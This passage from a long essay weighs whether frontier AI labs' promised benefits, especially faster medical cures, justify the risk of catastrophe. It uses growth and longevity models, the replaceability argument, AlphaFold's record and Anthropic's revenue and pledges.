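In the second model, society takes the whole risk at once in exchange for permanently faster growth. With γ at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. With γ close to 1, the limit is 35% without the longer lives and 57% with them. Longer life makes such a difference because it is "in the same units" as the danger, and people who are already rich still gain from living longer even though they gain little from more money.

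This gives the labs a good reason to talk about medicine more than about growth. It doesn't make the large risks in Jones's paper acceptable for any one lab to take, because he considers a planner who chooses for everyone between using AI and never using it. Jones recognises that delaying AI until it is safer may be best, but he doesn't include that option. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added it. After an error in the code was corrected in August 2025, the paper found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

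When Jones gives much more weight to the future and assumes AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argues that people who care about the future should give almost no weight to speed. The two results are compatible because Jones compares building AI with a world that never gets the longer lives. Future generations would lose a great deal in that world, but hardly anything if AI came six months late.

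Neither author gives a value for v, but each author's assumptions imply one. The next table puts both values on the same scale, with p₁ set to 0.9.

| Assumptions | v | Added risk that half a year would justify |
|---|---|---|
| *Astronomical Waste*: all future people count | Below 0.0000001 | Less than one in two billion |
| Jones, γ = 2: AI brings only growth | 0.2 | 0.1 percentage points |
| Jones, γ = 2: AI also halves the death rate | 0.65 | 0.3 percentage points |
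| People alive today, at the current death rate | 0.75 | 0.3 percentage points |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: one in 40 dies each year | 2.5 | 1.1 percentage points |

Even under the assumptions most favourable to speed, getting cures sooner justifies only about one extra percentage point of risk of catastrophe. Nobody can measure a lab's effect on that risk to within a percentage point, so a lab would need to be confident that it wasn't increasing the risk before it could use earlier cures to justify building AI.

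A safety-focused lab should also count the same people when it weighs AI's risks as when it weighs its benefits. Extinction is so much worse than other disasters partly because future generations would never exist. If the lab counts those generations, a six-month delay matters very little. If it counts only people alive today, the delay matters more, but extinction is less bad than the lab usually suggests.

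People also differ in how much they stand to gain from getting AI sooner. Bostrom and Jones both find that the poor have more reason to gamble on AI than people who are already comfortable, and Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick. A lab that speeds up AI's arrival decides for both a 75-year-old with cancer, who might reasonably want AI as soon as possible, and a healthy teenager, who would prefer to wait.

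### "If I don't, someone else will"

People defended decisions by saying that others would do the same thing before AI labs did. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the authorised Polish translation of his paper, Glover (2003) observes that people could defend almost any wrong this way, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer.

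Glover still takes the argument seriously, because he judges actions by their consequences. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, he accepts that an action isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he thinks people often overlook the differences their actions make.

For one thing, if the scientist turns down the weapons job, he might do more useful research elsewhere that his replacement would not have done. Similarly, people who could found a frontier AI lab might instead work on safety, policy, or narrow AI for medicine. The formula should therefore compare joining with the best thing they would otherwise do, which could make p₀ higher than it first appears.

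The scientist also influences his colleagues. He makes the work more respectable if he takes the job, but if he refuses it on principle, he can help to discredit the work and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that an obscure scientist would have little such influence, but thinks that someone like Bertrand Russell could have a great deal. The leaders of a frontier lab are much closer to Russell's position. But running a successful lab may get them a hearing from governments that they wouldn't get as outside critics.

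Glover also worries about what such a job does to the person who takes it. Someone who keeps doing, for complicated reasons, what he would normally condemn may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. This worry seems to apply to AI labs too, since Karnofsky describes feeling pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models fell below its danger thresholds.

Small effects still count. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, if ten labs each bring dangerous AI forward by a month, no lab can dismiss its own month as negligible.

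### How completely would others replace the lab?

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, have studied Glover's problem in the job market. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* considers someone who takes a job at a harmful bank to give away the salary. If someone else would have done the same work, taking the job causes much less harm than it seems to.

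Replacement usually has further effects, though. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the person who takes the job leaves another one empty, which somebody else then fills, and so on. One has to add up the effects along the whole chain. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its researchers would probably have worked for OpenAI or Google, its investors might have funded other AI companies, and many of its customers would have bought a rival's model. Others might have left the field. Without Anthropic, there would therefore have been less frontier research, but the reduction would have been smaller than the amount Anthropic does.

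Suppose a lab's work advances the frontier by six months, but its rivals would have made up four of those months without it. Then d is two months rather than six, and with v at 1 the gain from timing falls from 0.45 to 0.15. If the rivals would have made up all six months, the gain is zero. The stronger a lab's excuse that someone else would build AI anyway, the less credit it can take for bringing the benefits sooner.

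The lab can also claim less credit for improving safety if other companies would soon have adopted similar precautions anyway, because p₁ and p₀ are then closer together. A lab might have evidence that rivals would replace its dangerous work but not its safety work, but it can't assume this.

A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre objects that the replaceability argument has "no moral limit to what it can justify". It discusses the philosopher William MacAskill's view that a well-meaning person could take even a very evil job and do it badly on purpose. People who think some actions are wrong whatever their consequences won't accept this, and they could also object to exposing everyone to a risk of extinction without their consent. The formula can't be used to answer that objection because it covers only outcomes.

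### Rivals respond

This section has so far assumed that rivals only fill a gap, but they also react to competition. A strong new competitor may lead them to raise more money, release models sooner, and spend less time testing. Suppose the new lab's safety research would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point if nobody reacted, but the added competition raises it by 0.8 points. The lab then reduces the risk by a net 0.2 points. If competition adds 1.5 points instead, the lab increases the risk by a net 0.5 points, even though its own work is excellent.

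Safety research can change what rivals do. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that developers who care mainly about their own survival have reason to take larger risks than would be good for humanity. If a careful lab publishes a method that makes AI safer, a selfish rival may use it to launch earlier rather than more safely. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. Labs shouldn't necessarily keep such methods secret, though, because a rival determined to launch anyway would be safer with them.

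Several labs can also each reason correctly and together make a good outcome less likely. Suppose five careful labs are deciding whether to build frontier AI. If none of them builds it, the chance of a good outcome is 90%. If four do, competition lowers that chance to 79%, and the fifth lab's safety work would raise it to 80%. Each lab expects the other four to go ahead, so each correctly concludes that joining will improve the odds. All five join, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% instead of 90%.

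Glover thinks it can be misleading to ask what would happen if everybody acted this way. A country that gave up its weapons because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed if nobody else disarmed. Parfit came to a similar view in *What We Together Do* (1988). He had once argued that people should consider not only the effects of their own actions but also the effects of what they do together, but he withdrew this claim and concluded that "we never need to appeal to these effects". On this view, the fifth group makes no mistake by joining if it can't influence the other four.

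It then matters whether one lab's decision can affect what other labs do. Glover describes "spirals", in which each person who does something makes others more likely to do it, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. The founding of AI labs has looked a little like this, because distrust of one lab has helped produce the next. A new lab therefore has to count the competitors it will provoke or inspire. It should also consider whether it could persuade the others to accept a joint limit, which in the example would be worth ten times as much as joining.

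Publishing the participation argument may add to the problem. Glover discusses the worry that if people generally believed they could do harmful things whenever it made no difference, many would use this as an excuse when it did make a difference. The participation argument can be abused in the same way, because any lab can call itself more careful than its rivals and outsiders have trouble telling which labs are right.

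### What a careful lab could still change

The lab's most direct reply is that it makes a good outcome more likely. Amodei points to Anthropic's influence on other companies, and suggests in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that well-made AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

Bostrom's 2026 paper suggests another way a leading lab could help. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the system they actually need to make safe, instead of weaker ones. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then wait for months or a few years before using it widely. A lab with a lead could pause like this without a treaty, but only until a competitor caught up.

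If safety work reduced the risk by 90% a year during that period, a three-month pause would cut a 10% risk to 5.6%. That is worth 4.4 on the scale in the example, almost ten times the value of getting AI half a year sooner at v = 1. But the lab would have to be ahead, stay ahead for three months, and choose to wait. Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was leading, and that any lead amounted to a few months. If a competitor caught up and launched something more dangerous, the pause would achieve much less.

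The best reply about the benefits themselves is that the lab changes which of them arrive and who gets them. Amodei said that many benefits seemed inevitable, not all of them. A company might develop treatments for diseases that mostly affect poor people, charge less in poor countries, or refuse to sell surveillance tools to a dictator. The good outcome would then be worth B₁ with the lab and B₀ without it, which adds a new term to the formula:

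**Value of joining = (p₁ − p₀)(B₀ + C) + p₁(B₁ − B₀) + p₁vd**

If the lab makes a good future better by 1% of what is at stake, this term is worth 0.9, twice the gain from bringing that future forward by half a year. So benefits can count in favour of one lab's decision to build AI even if the lab doesn't speed anything up.

A lab that cites AI's benefits to justify building it still has to show that others wouldn't deliver those benefits anyway. Amodei's hope that democracies will lead in AI gives Anthropic little reason to exist if OpenAI and Google would keep the United States ahead without it. A cure for a common cancer is also a weak example, because many companies would want to sell it. A cheap treatment for a disease that affects only people who can't pay would be a much better example.

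## What does AlphaFold prove about DeepMind's mission?

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins, is the best evidence any of these labs has that AI can deliver the benefits they promise. It solved a problem that biologists had worked on for fifty years. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis calls it the "proof point" for using AI to improve human health. But AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of molecules, while DeepMind's mission is to build AI with all the abilities of the human mind.

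### Step two came first

In 2010, DeepMind's founders promised investors that they would solve intelligence and then everything else. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June 2026, Hassabis explains that this meant building AGI first. He saw too many big questions about physics and the mind to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help scientists answer them faster. He thinks the plan has gone "unbelievably well" and that DeepMind might start using the slogan again.

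DeepMind began with games, because a program can practise them endlessly and the score shows whether it is improving. Its first system had to learn the 1970s video game Pong from the pixels alone. For months it couldn't win a point, and DeepMind was running out of its couple of million dollars. In 2016 another system, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and examined only those. Hassabis thought a similar approach could work for proteins, and DeepMind started AlphaFold as soon as the team got back from the match in Seoul.

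DeepMind therefore reached step two before finishing step one. AlphaFold solved a major scientific problem in 2020, but in July 2026 Hassabis still described AGI as probably a few years away.

### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, often within milliseconds. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and many drugs work by attaching to part of it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape meant growing crystals and firing X-rays at them, or using expensive electron microscopes, and a single structure could take years. After decades, biologists had about 150,000 structures, out of some 200 million known proteins.

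Biologists have thought for half a century that a protein's amino acid sequence should be enough to predict its shape. But a computer can't try every possibility, because an average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, according to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

AlphaFold 2, the version that solved the problem, takes in a protein's sequence and looks up similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch when the protein folds. The system combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures to predict where each atom is, and it scores how reliable each part of the prediction is.

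DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. CASP scores each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly by how many amino acids are close to their correct positions, and a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and CASP's organizers declared the problem solved. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

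AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's static structure, but proteins move and act on one another. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact. Hassabis hopes eventually to simulate a whole cell, which would be much harder because cells depend on long cascades of interactions among many molecules.

In 2021 DeepMind was planning a service that would predict protein structures on request when Hassabis worked out in a meeting that it could predict all 200 million. At ten seconds each, one machine would need about 63 years, so 64 machines could finish in a year. DeepMind put the results in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis says that it seemed right to give something back because AlphaFold had learned from public data, and that no single organisation could have explored all the uses. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper received half of the Nobel Prize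 in Chemistry for AlphaFold (Perrigo, 2025, *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*).

### What researchers gained from it

Hassabis usually describes AlphaFold's influence by counting its users. A University of Cambridge profile quotes him as saying that two million researchers use it and that papers have cited it more than 30,000 times. By 2026 he put the number at three million researchers in 190 countries. These numbers show that AlphaFold is popular and easy to access, but they don't measure how much it helps research. A student who looks up one structure counts as much as a laboratory that has reorganised its work around the database, and researchers cite a standard tool regardless of how much time it saved them.

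He also says that predicting all the structures was like doing "a billion years of PhD time" in one year. That is five years for each of 200 million proteins. Nobody would have spent five years on most of them, so the comparison greatly overstates how much work AlphaFold saved.

Measuring AlphaFold's effect requires comparing researchers who used it with similar researchers who didn't. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that AlphaFold 2's users submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold predicts structures without experiments, but a good prediction can also help a laboratory interpret its own experimental data. Hassabis's favourite example is the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Within about a year of AlphaFold's release, several teams had worked out much of the complex's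 structure by combining predictions with experimental data.

The 40% figure probably overstates AlphaFold's effect, because researchers chose whether to use it. Ambitious and well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first, and they might have produced more structures anyway. It also takes several more steps to get from new structures to better health.

AlphaFold may matter most in fields where few people could afford the experiments. Hassabis mentions plant scientists and DNDi, a non-profit that develops drugs for neglected diseases. DNDi's researchers can now go straight from a predicted structure to looking for a drug. Rich companies have little reason to do this work, so the free database is a good example of a benefit people might not otherwise have received.

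DeepMind may also have solved the problem many years before anyone else would have. Hassabis recalls that most people thought a solution was at least 10 or 20 years away. If they were right, AlphaFold's counterfactual impact was much larger than a frontier lab can claim when its rivals are a few months behind. But experts have often been wrong about how fast AI would improve, and another group might have succeeded sooner than they expected.

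### From protein structures to medicines

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn this work into drugs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spun it out of DeepMind and is still a major investor.

Knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of developing a drug. Researchers must first find a protein that matters in the disease, then design a compound that attaches to the right part of it. The compound should not attach to the body's other proteins, because that can cause side effects. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis tells Abram how AI could check a proposed compound against all 20,000 or so human proteins, change it and check again. Chemists would make and test only the best candidates. He hopes this will cut drug discovery from years to months.

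Investors have put $7.7 billion into Isomorphic in less than two years. The company raised $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026. In November it raised another $5 billion, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, Fierce Biotech). After the $2.1 billion round, Hassabis told Fortune that the obvious short-term use for the money was more computing power.

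Isomorphic Labs has not yet announced a trial in people. In an interview published in February 2026, Hassabis said some cancer drugs were in early preclinical testing, the stage before human trials, and that he hoped to start moving towards clinical trials by the end of the year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" and said the new money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials". Five years is not unusually long for a new drug company to reach this point, but so far there is stronger evidence that investors have confidence in Isomorphic than that it can develop medicines faster.

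Isomorphic also keeps its drug design system to itself, whereas DeepMind gave AlphaFold's predictions away. Hassabis plans to earn money from treating diseases that affect rich countries. If AI then cuts the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, the company could develop treatments for poor countries without needing a profit. For costs to fall that far, clinical trials would also have to become much cheaper.

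### No AI-discovered drug has approval yet

Other companies are further ahead, but by 18 November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates.

| Drug | Condition | Stage | Role of AI | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis, a skin disease | FDA review | Machine learning and physics simulations helped assess over 13,000 compounds | FDA decision in early 2027 |
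| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 since September 2026 | Generative AI found the target and designed the molecule | About October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials | AI improved an antibody | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the best results. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. But it is a poor test of what AI can do alone, because Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, relied partly on physics simulations, and biologists already knew the target. Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

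Rentosertib is a better test because AI contributed to both main steps. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. The new trial will treat about 320 people for a year.

Other AI-designed candidates have already failed, one in Phase 1 and another in Phase 2. This is normal for new drugs. By the FDA's figures, about 70% pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those that remain pass Phase 3, so 6% or 7% pass all three. Hassabis told Abram that Isomorphic had 18 or 19 programmes. At those rates, they would produce about one medicine even if all of them reached trials. Isomorphic hopes to do better, but nobody will know whether it has until many of its drugs have been through trials.

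AlphaFold has probably helped with more drugs than appear on any list of AI-designed drugs, because researchers can use it for one step and do the rest in the usual way. Hassabis says some of the drugs it has helped with are now in trials and hopes for dozens within a few years, but he says most of the work is still at the stage of understanding diseases.

### Do the benefits depend on general AI?

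AlphaFold shows that AI can produce a large benefit. The case for building AGI also assumes that such benefits depend on general AI, and AlphaFold is evidence against that. Perrigo writes that people in the industry see it as "almost hopelessly narrow", since it can't carry out research and lacks information about the wider world. Yet it did more for biology than any general system of its time. For this reason, some campaigners would allow only narrow AI.

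Hassabis accepts much of this argument. He told Abram that specialised systems like AlphaFold could have started to benefit people, perhaps with cures for cancer, while researchers took another decade or two to build AGI carefully.

The best reply is that protein folding suited narrow AI unusually well. Hassabis looks for three things in a scientific problem: a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three, but many important problems don't. Scientists looking for the cause of Alzheimer's disease, for example, can't train a model on 150,000 diseases whose causes they already know.

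A general system might help with such problems because it could read the research, propose an explanation, and design experiments to collect the missing data. Hassabis thinks asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and AlphaFold can't do that. So its success doesn't show that narrow AI could deliver every benefit the labs envision, nor does it show that general AI could.

Another reply is that DeepMind's pursuit of AGI made AlphaFold possible. AlphaFold did use the lesson from AlphaGo that a system can learn where to search, and Hassabis describes it as a specialised system that uses many ideas from general ones. But AlphaFold required research on general methods, not a finished general AI. AlphaFold 2 won at CASP two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the commercial race intensified.

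A stronger version of this reply concerns funding. Hassabis credits Google with giving DeepMind the time and computing power for hard scientific problems, and Google is spending heavily because general AI could do much of the world's paid work. Perrigo points out that a company with shareholders can't keep giving expensive tools away, so profits from general AI may have to pay for future AlphaFolds. This argument was more convincing in DeepMind's early years, when investors found its plan confusing, than it is now that Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion for drug design alone. But Isomorphic's investors may still be counting on progress in general AI, because the company combines its specialised models with AI agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems".

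The best evidence for general systems comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude, which Anthropic built as a general assistant, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A general system can therefore help make a historic discovery in a field it wasn't specially designed for.

This is weaker evidence about medicine. In a January 2026 Davos discussion published by the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said that mathematics and coding were easier to automate because people can check the answers. Checking a new chemical compound may require a slow experiment. In his conversation with Manyika, he also said that proposing a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem. By that standard, even proving the hypothesis would fall short of true scientific creativity.

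### The slower path Hassabis says he wanted

Hassabis has repeatedly said that he would prefer a slower and more scientific approach to AGI:

- November 2022: "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.
- August 2025: He told the Guardian that he would have preferred to keep AI "in the lab for longer" while building more systems of AlphaFold's kind. Fanatical Futurist (2025) reprinted the remark.
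- 20 January 2026: Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he answered, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that it would be no use unless the whole world agreed, at least on minimum standards.
- January 2026: In the Davos discussion with Amodei, he said a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would require coordination.
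- June 2026: In the conversation McDowell published, he said that with a magic wand he would have had AGI built at a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share. It might have arrived ten years later, with more AlphaFolds in the meantime.
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs.

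With the ten-year figure, the formula from the previous section can estimate how much his preferred path must reduce risk to justify the delay. Counting only people alive today, and assuming the current death rate and a 90% chance of a good outcome on the fast path, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points. If narrow AI would provide half of the health benefits during those years, people would lose half as much by waiting, and a cut of about 3.4 points would be enough. More systems like AlphaFold would therefore make it easier to justify building AGI slowly.

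Hassabis says he is racing anyway because "we have to deal with the world as we find it". He calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by moving faster whatever the others do, even though all would be better off slowing down together. This is close to Anthropic's participation argument. He also sees some advantages in the race, because it gives the public time to get used to AI and lets millions of users find flaws that a lab's own tests miss.

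After the Bloomberg interview, Robert Wright pointed out in his newsletter that it is easy to support a pause that depends on everyone else agreeing, since nobody expected all the other companies to be willing any time soon. Hassabis has also competed hard at Google. In 2023 Google merged its two AI groups under him, and he told Fortune that he was "very proud" of getting the company to release products quickly again. Fortune credits Google's Gemini 3 model with helping push OpenAI to declare a "code red". Whatever Hassabis would have preferred, DeepMind has made the race more intense.

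Perrigo gives another reason to doubt that good intentions survive competition. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis insisted on a contract that banned military uses of its technology, but that ban is no longer in force. Hassabis denies that he gave it up to keep access to Google's computing power, and says the world has become more dangerous.

In July, Hassabis went beyond expressing regret and proposed a U.S.-led AI watchdog. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the watchdog could slow the whole industry if dangers grew. Semafor described this as a potential mandated pause, but Hassabis wrote only of "coordinating a slowdown" if necessary. He didn't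 say what evidence would trigger a slowdown or how it would bind a foreign lab that didn't need American customers.

Three weeks later, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive during a restructuring that followed delays to its models and several prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is still chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, where the work is much closer to the path he says he would have chosen.

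## Do the labs' revenue and programmes match the benefits they promise?

DeepMind can point to AlphaFold. Anthropic has made more detailed promises but has nothing comparable in biology. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), now shows outsiders how it makes money. Anthropic filed it in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and updated it several times in November.

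Amodei's timelines in "Machines of Loving Grace" start when powerful AI arrives, so Anthropic hasn't broken a promise by not curing any diseases yet. But its sales, spending and gifts are good evidence of which benefits it is working on and how hard.

### Who pays for Claude

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $33 billion.

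Much of this revenue comes from programming and from businesses. Before the filing, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the coding tool Claude Code the biggest driver of growth and said that it and enterprise customers together brought in more than half of revenue. Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February, about 13% of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue. Coding's full share must be larger, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools.

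Rijo (2026) lists the prospectus's customer counts in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including more than 1,900 who brought in over $1 million and about 250 who brought in over $10 million. These counts group customers only by how much they spend, so readers can't use them to work out how much revenue comes from medicine or from poor countries.

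Anthropic's data on how people use Claude are more helpful, though older. For the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, the company sorted a sample of Claude conversations by task. Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, made up 36% of the sample, and scientific tasks made up 7.2%. India had about a quarter of the Claude use expected for its working-age population, and Nigeria had a fifth.

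If science's share of revenue matched its share of conversations, it would have brought in about $2.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That estimate is probably too high, because business customers use Claude even more for coding. It would also include a lot of routine work, such as tidying a chemist's spreadsheet.

Anthropic's spending helps to explain this pattern. By November it had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, including $121 billion for Google's cloud. Rijo reports that the contracts run over the next two decades, so they average about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. A new drug usually earns nothing for a decade, so a lab with bills this large first has to sell something that brings in money right away, such as software that writes code.

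### Cures in the pitch to investors

Curing disease is nevertheless the first benefit Anthropic describes to investors. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the company's belief that AI will greatly speed up medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". The company names cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, which is close to the list in Amodei's 2024 essay. In a video for investors, Amodei said that if "we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

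Anthropic describes what it has already done much more cautiously. It reports in its prospectus that Claude has helped it discover a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a tool for biologists, possibly for editing genes. Because a company can be held liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, this wording probably reflects how early the work is.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, cures are also part of Anthropic's plan to keep growing, and experts expect them to open lucrative markets. In 2024 Amodei described cures as something for humanity to fight for. Their value as a source of growth does less to explain why Anthropic in particular has to exist, because its rivals would want to sell cures too.

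Turner and Mowshowitz disagree about the tone of Anthropic's prospectus. Turner thinks the company is asking investors to believe in a technology too consequential for ordinary commercial incentives to manage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. They can both be right, because Turner is responding to the scale of the ambitions and Mowshowitz to how briefly Anthropic mentions extinction. Investors therefore read more about the benefits than about the catastrophe that Anthropic gives as its reason for being careful.

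### Five promises and what Anthropic does about them

The table sets the five areas of "Machines of Loving Grace" beside Anthropic's main activities in late 2026.

| Area | Promised | What Anthropic sells | What it gives | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention or treatment of most disease | Claude Science, and Claude for drug companies | Discounts for scientific institutions | Faster paperwork and some laboratory findings, but no approved drug |
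| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness | General Claude | No separate programme among its main gifts | No treatment |
| Poverty | Better health than rich countries have now, and perhaps 20% annual growth | General Claude | Discounts for nonprofits, and possible grants from a new fund | None of the promised gains |
| Peace and governance | Democracies in the lead, with fairer courts and services | General Claude | $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards | State transparency laws that it supported |
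| Work and meaning | A good life without paid work, in a reorganised economy | Claude Code and other tools that automate work | $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and a $150 million fellowship | Too early to judge |

Anthropic does most to advance biology, where Amodei expected markets to deliver many of the benefits anyway, and much less to reduce poverty, where he doubted that they would. A cheap general model may still help a clinic in Nigeria, but a lab that took his essay as its plan would have put more of its own effort into the problems he thought companies had least reason to work on.

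Anthropic's spending on research into AI's effect on jobs is harder to judge. Its $200 million budget is substantial, and few companies pay to study the harm their products may do. But Anthropic earns its money partly by automating the work being studied, and in the third quarter it took in $200 million about every 26 hours.

### What Claude has done for medicine

Anthropic has worked closely with six organisations that develop or finance drugs, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines, which developed the asthma antibody GB-0895. It has also started its own drug programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of muscle-wasting diseases. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the company will have to improve Claude further before AI can fulfil its potential in medicine.

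The results come from very different parts of drug development. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that Claude Code helped scientists make components of a cancer therapy 70% smaller while increasing cell activity tenfold, and that a large drug company uses Claude to predict whether clinical trials will succeed.

Faster document review is a real saving, but it may shorten drug development only slightly. If review held up a ten-year project for two months, cutting that time by 89% would bring the drug forward by less than eight weeks, or about 1.5% of the project's length. The smaller cancer therapy is closer to what Amodei promised because it concerns the treatment itself, but it is still a laboratory finding, and most treatments that look promising in cells fail in people.

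Muscular dystrophy is the most revealing choice because drug companies have often neglected rare diseases, which have few patients, so Anthropic might produce a treatment that nobody else would have. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) revealed in September that Anthropic had gone beyond computer work and set up its own biology laboratory for its drug programme. But companies can charge hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for a rare-disease drug, so a small market can still be profitable. The programme would be strong evidence of public benefit if Anthropic sold the drug at a price most families and health systems could pay.

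### The gifts are large, but most haven't been made

Anthropic and its owners have promised much more money than medicine has received so far. The table draws mainly on *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) and values shares at $83, the price at which Anthropic first sold them to the public.

| Commitment | Announced | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits | June 2026 | $150 million | At least 400 nonprofits will get help |
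| Studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs | By October 2026 | $200 million | Committed |
| San Francisco Foundation | November 2026 | $50 million through 2027 | First $500,000 granted |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | October 2026 | About $70 billion in shares | No timetable for giving |
| Employees' donations and the company's match | Continuing | About $20 billion pledged, plus $46 billion | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |
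| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | January 2026 | $112 billion | Revocable, with no dates or recipients |

The first three commitments total $400 million, about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic will spend some of the money later. They also have little to do with the world's poorest people. The San Francisco gift is for nonprofits in the Bay Area, one of the richest places on Earth. The first grants went to a food bank, a shelter, a community charity and the firefighters' toy programme.

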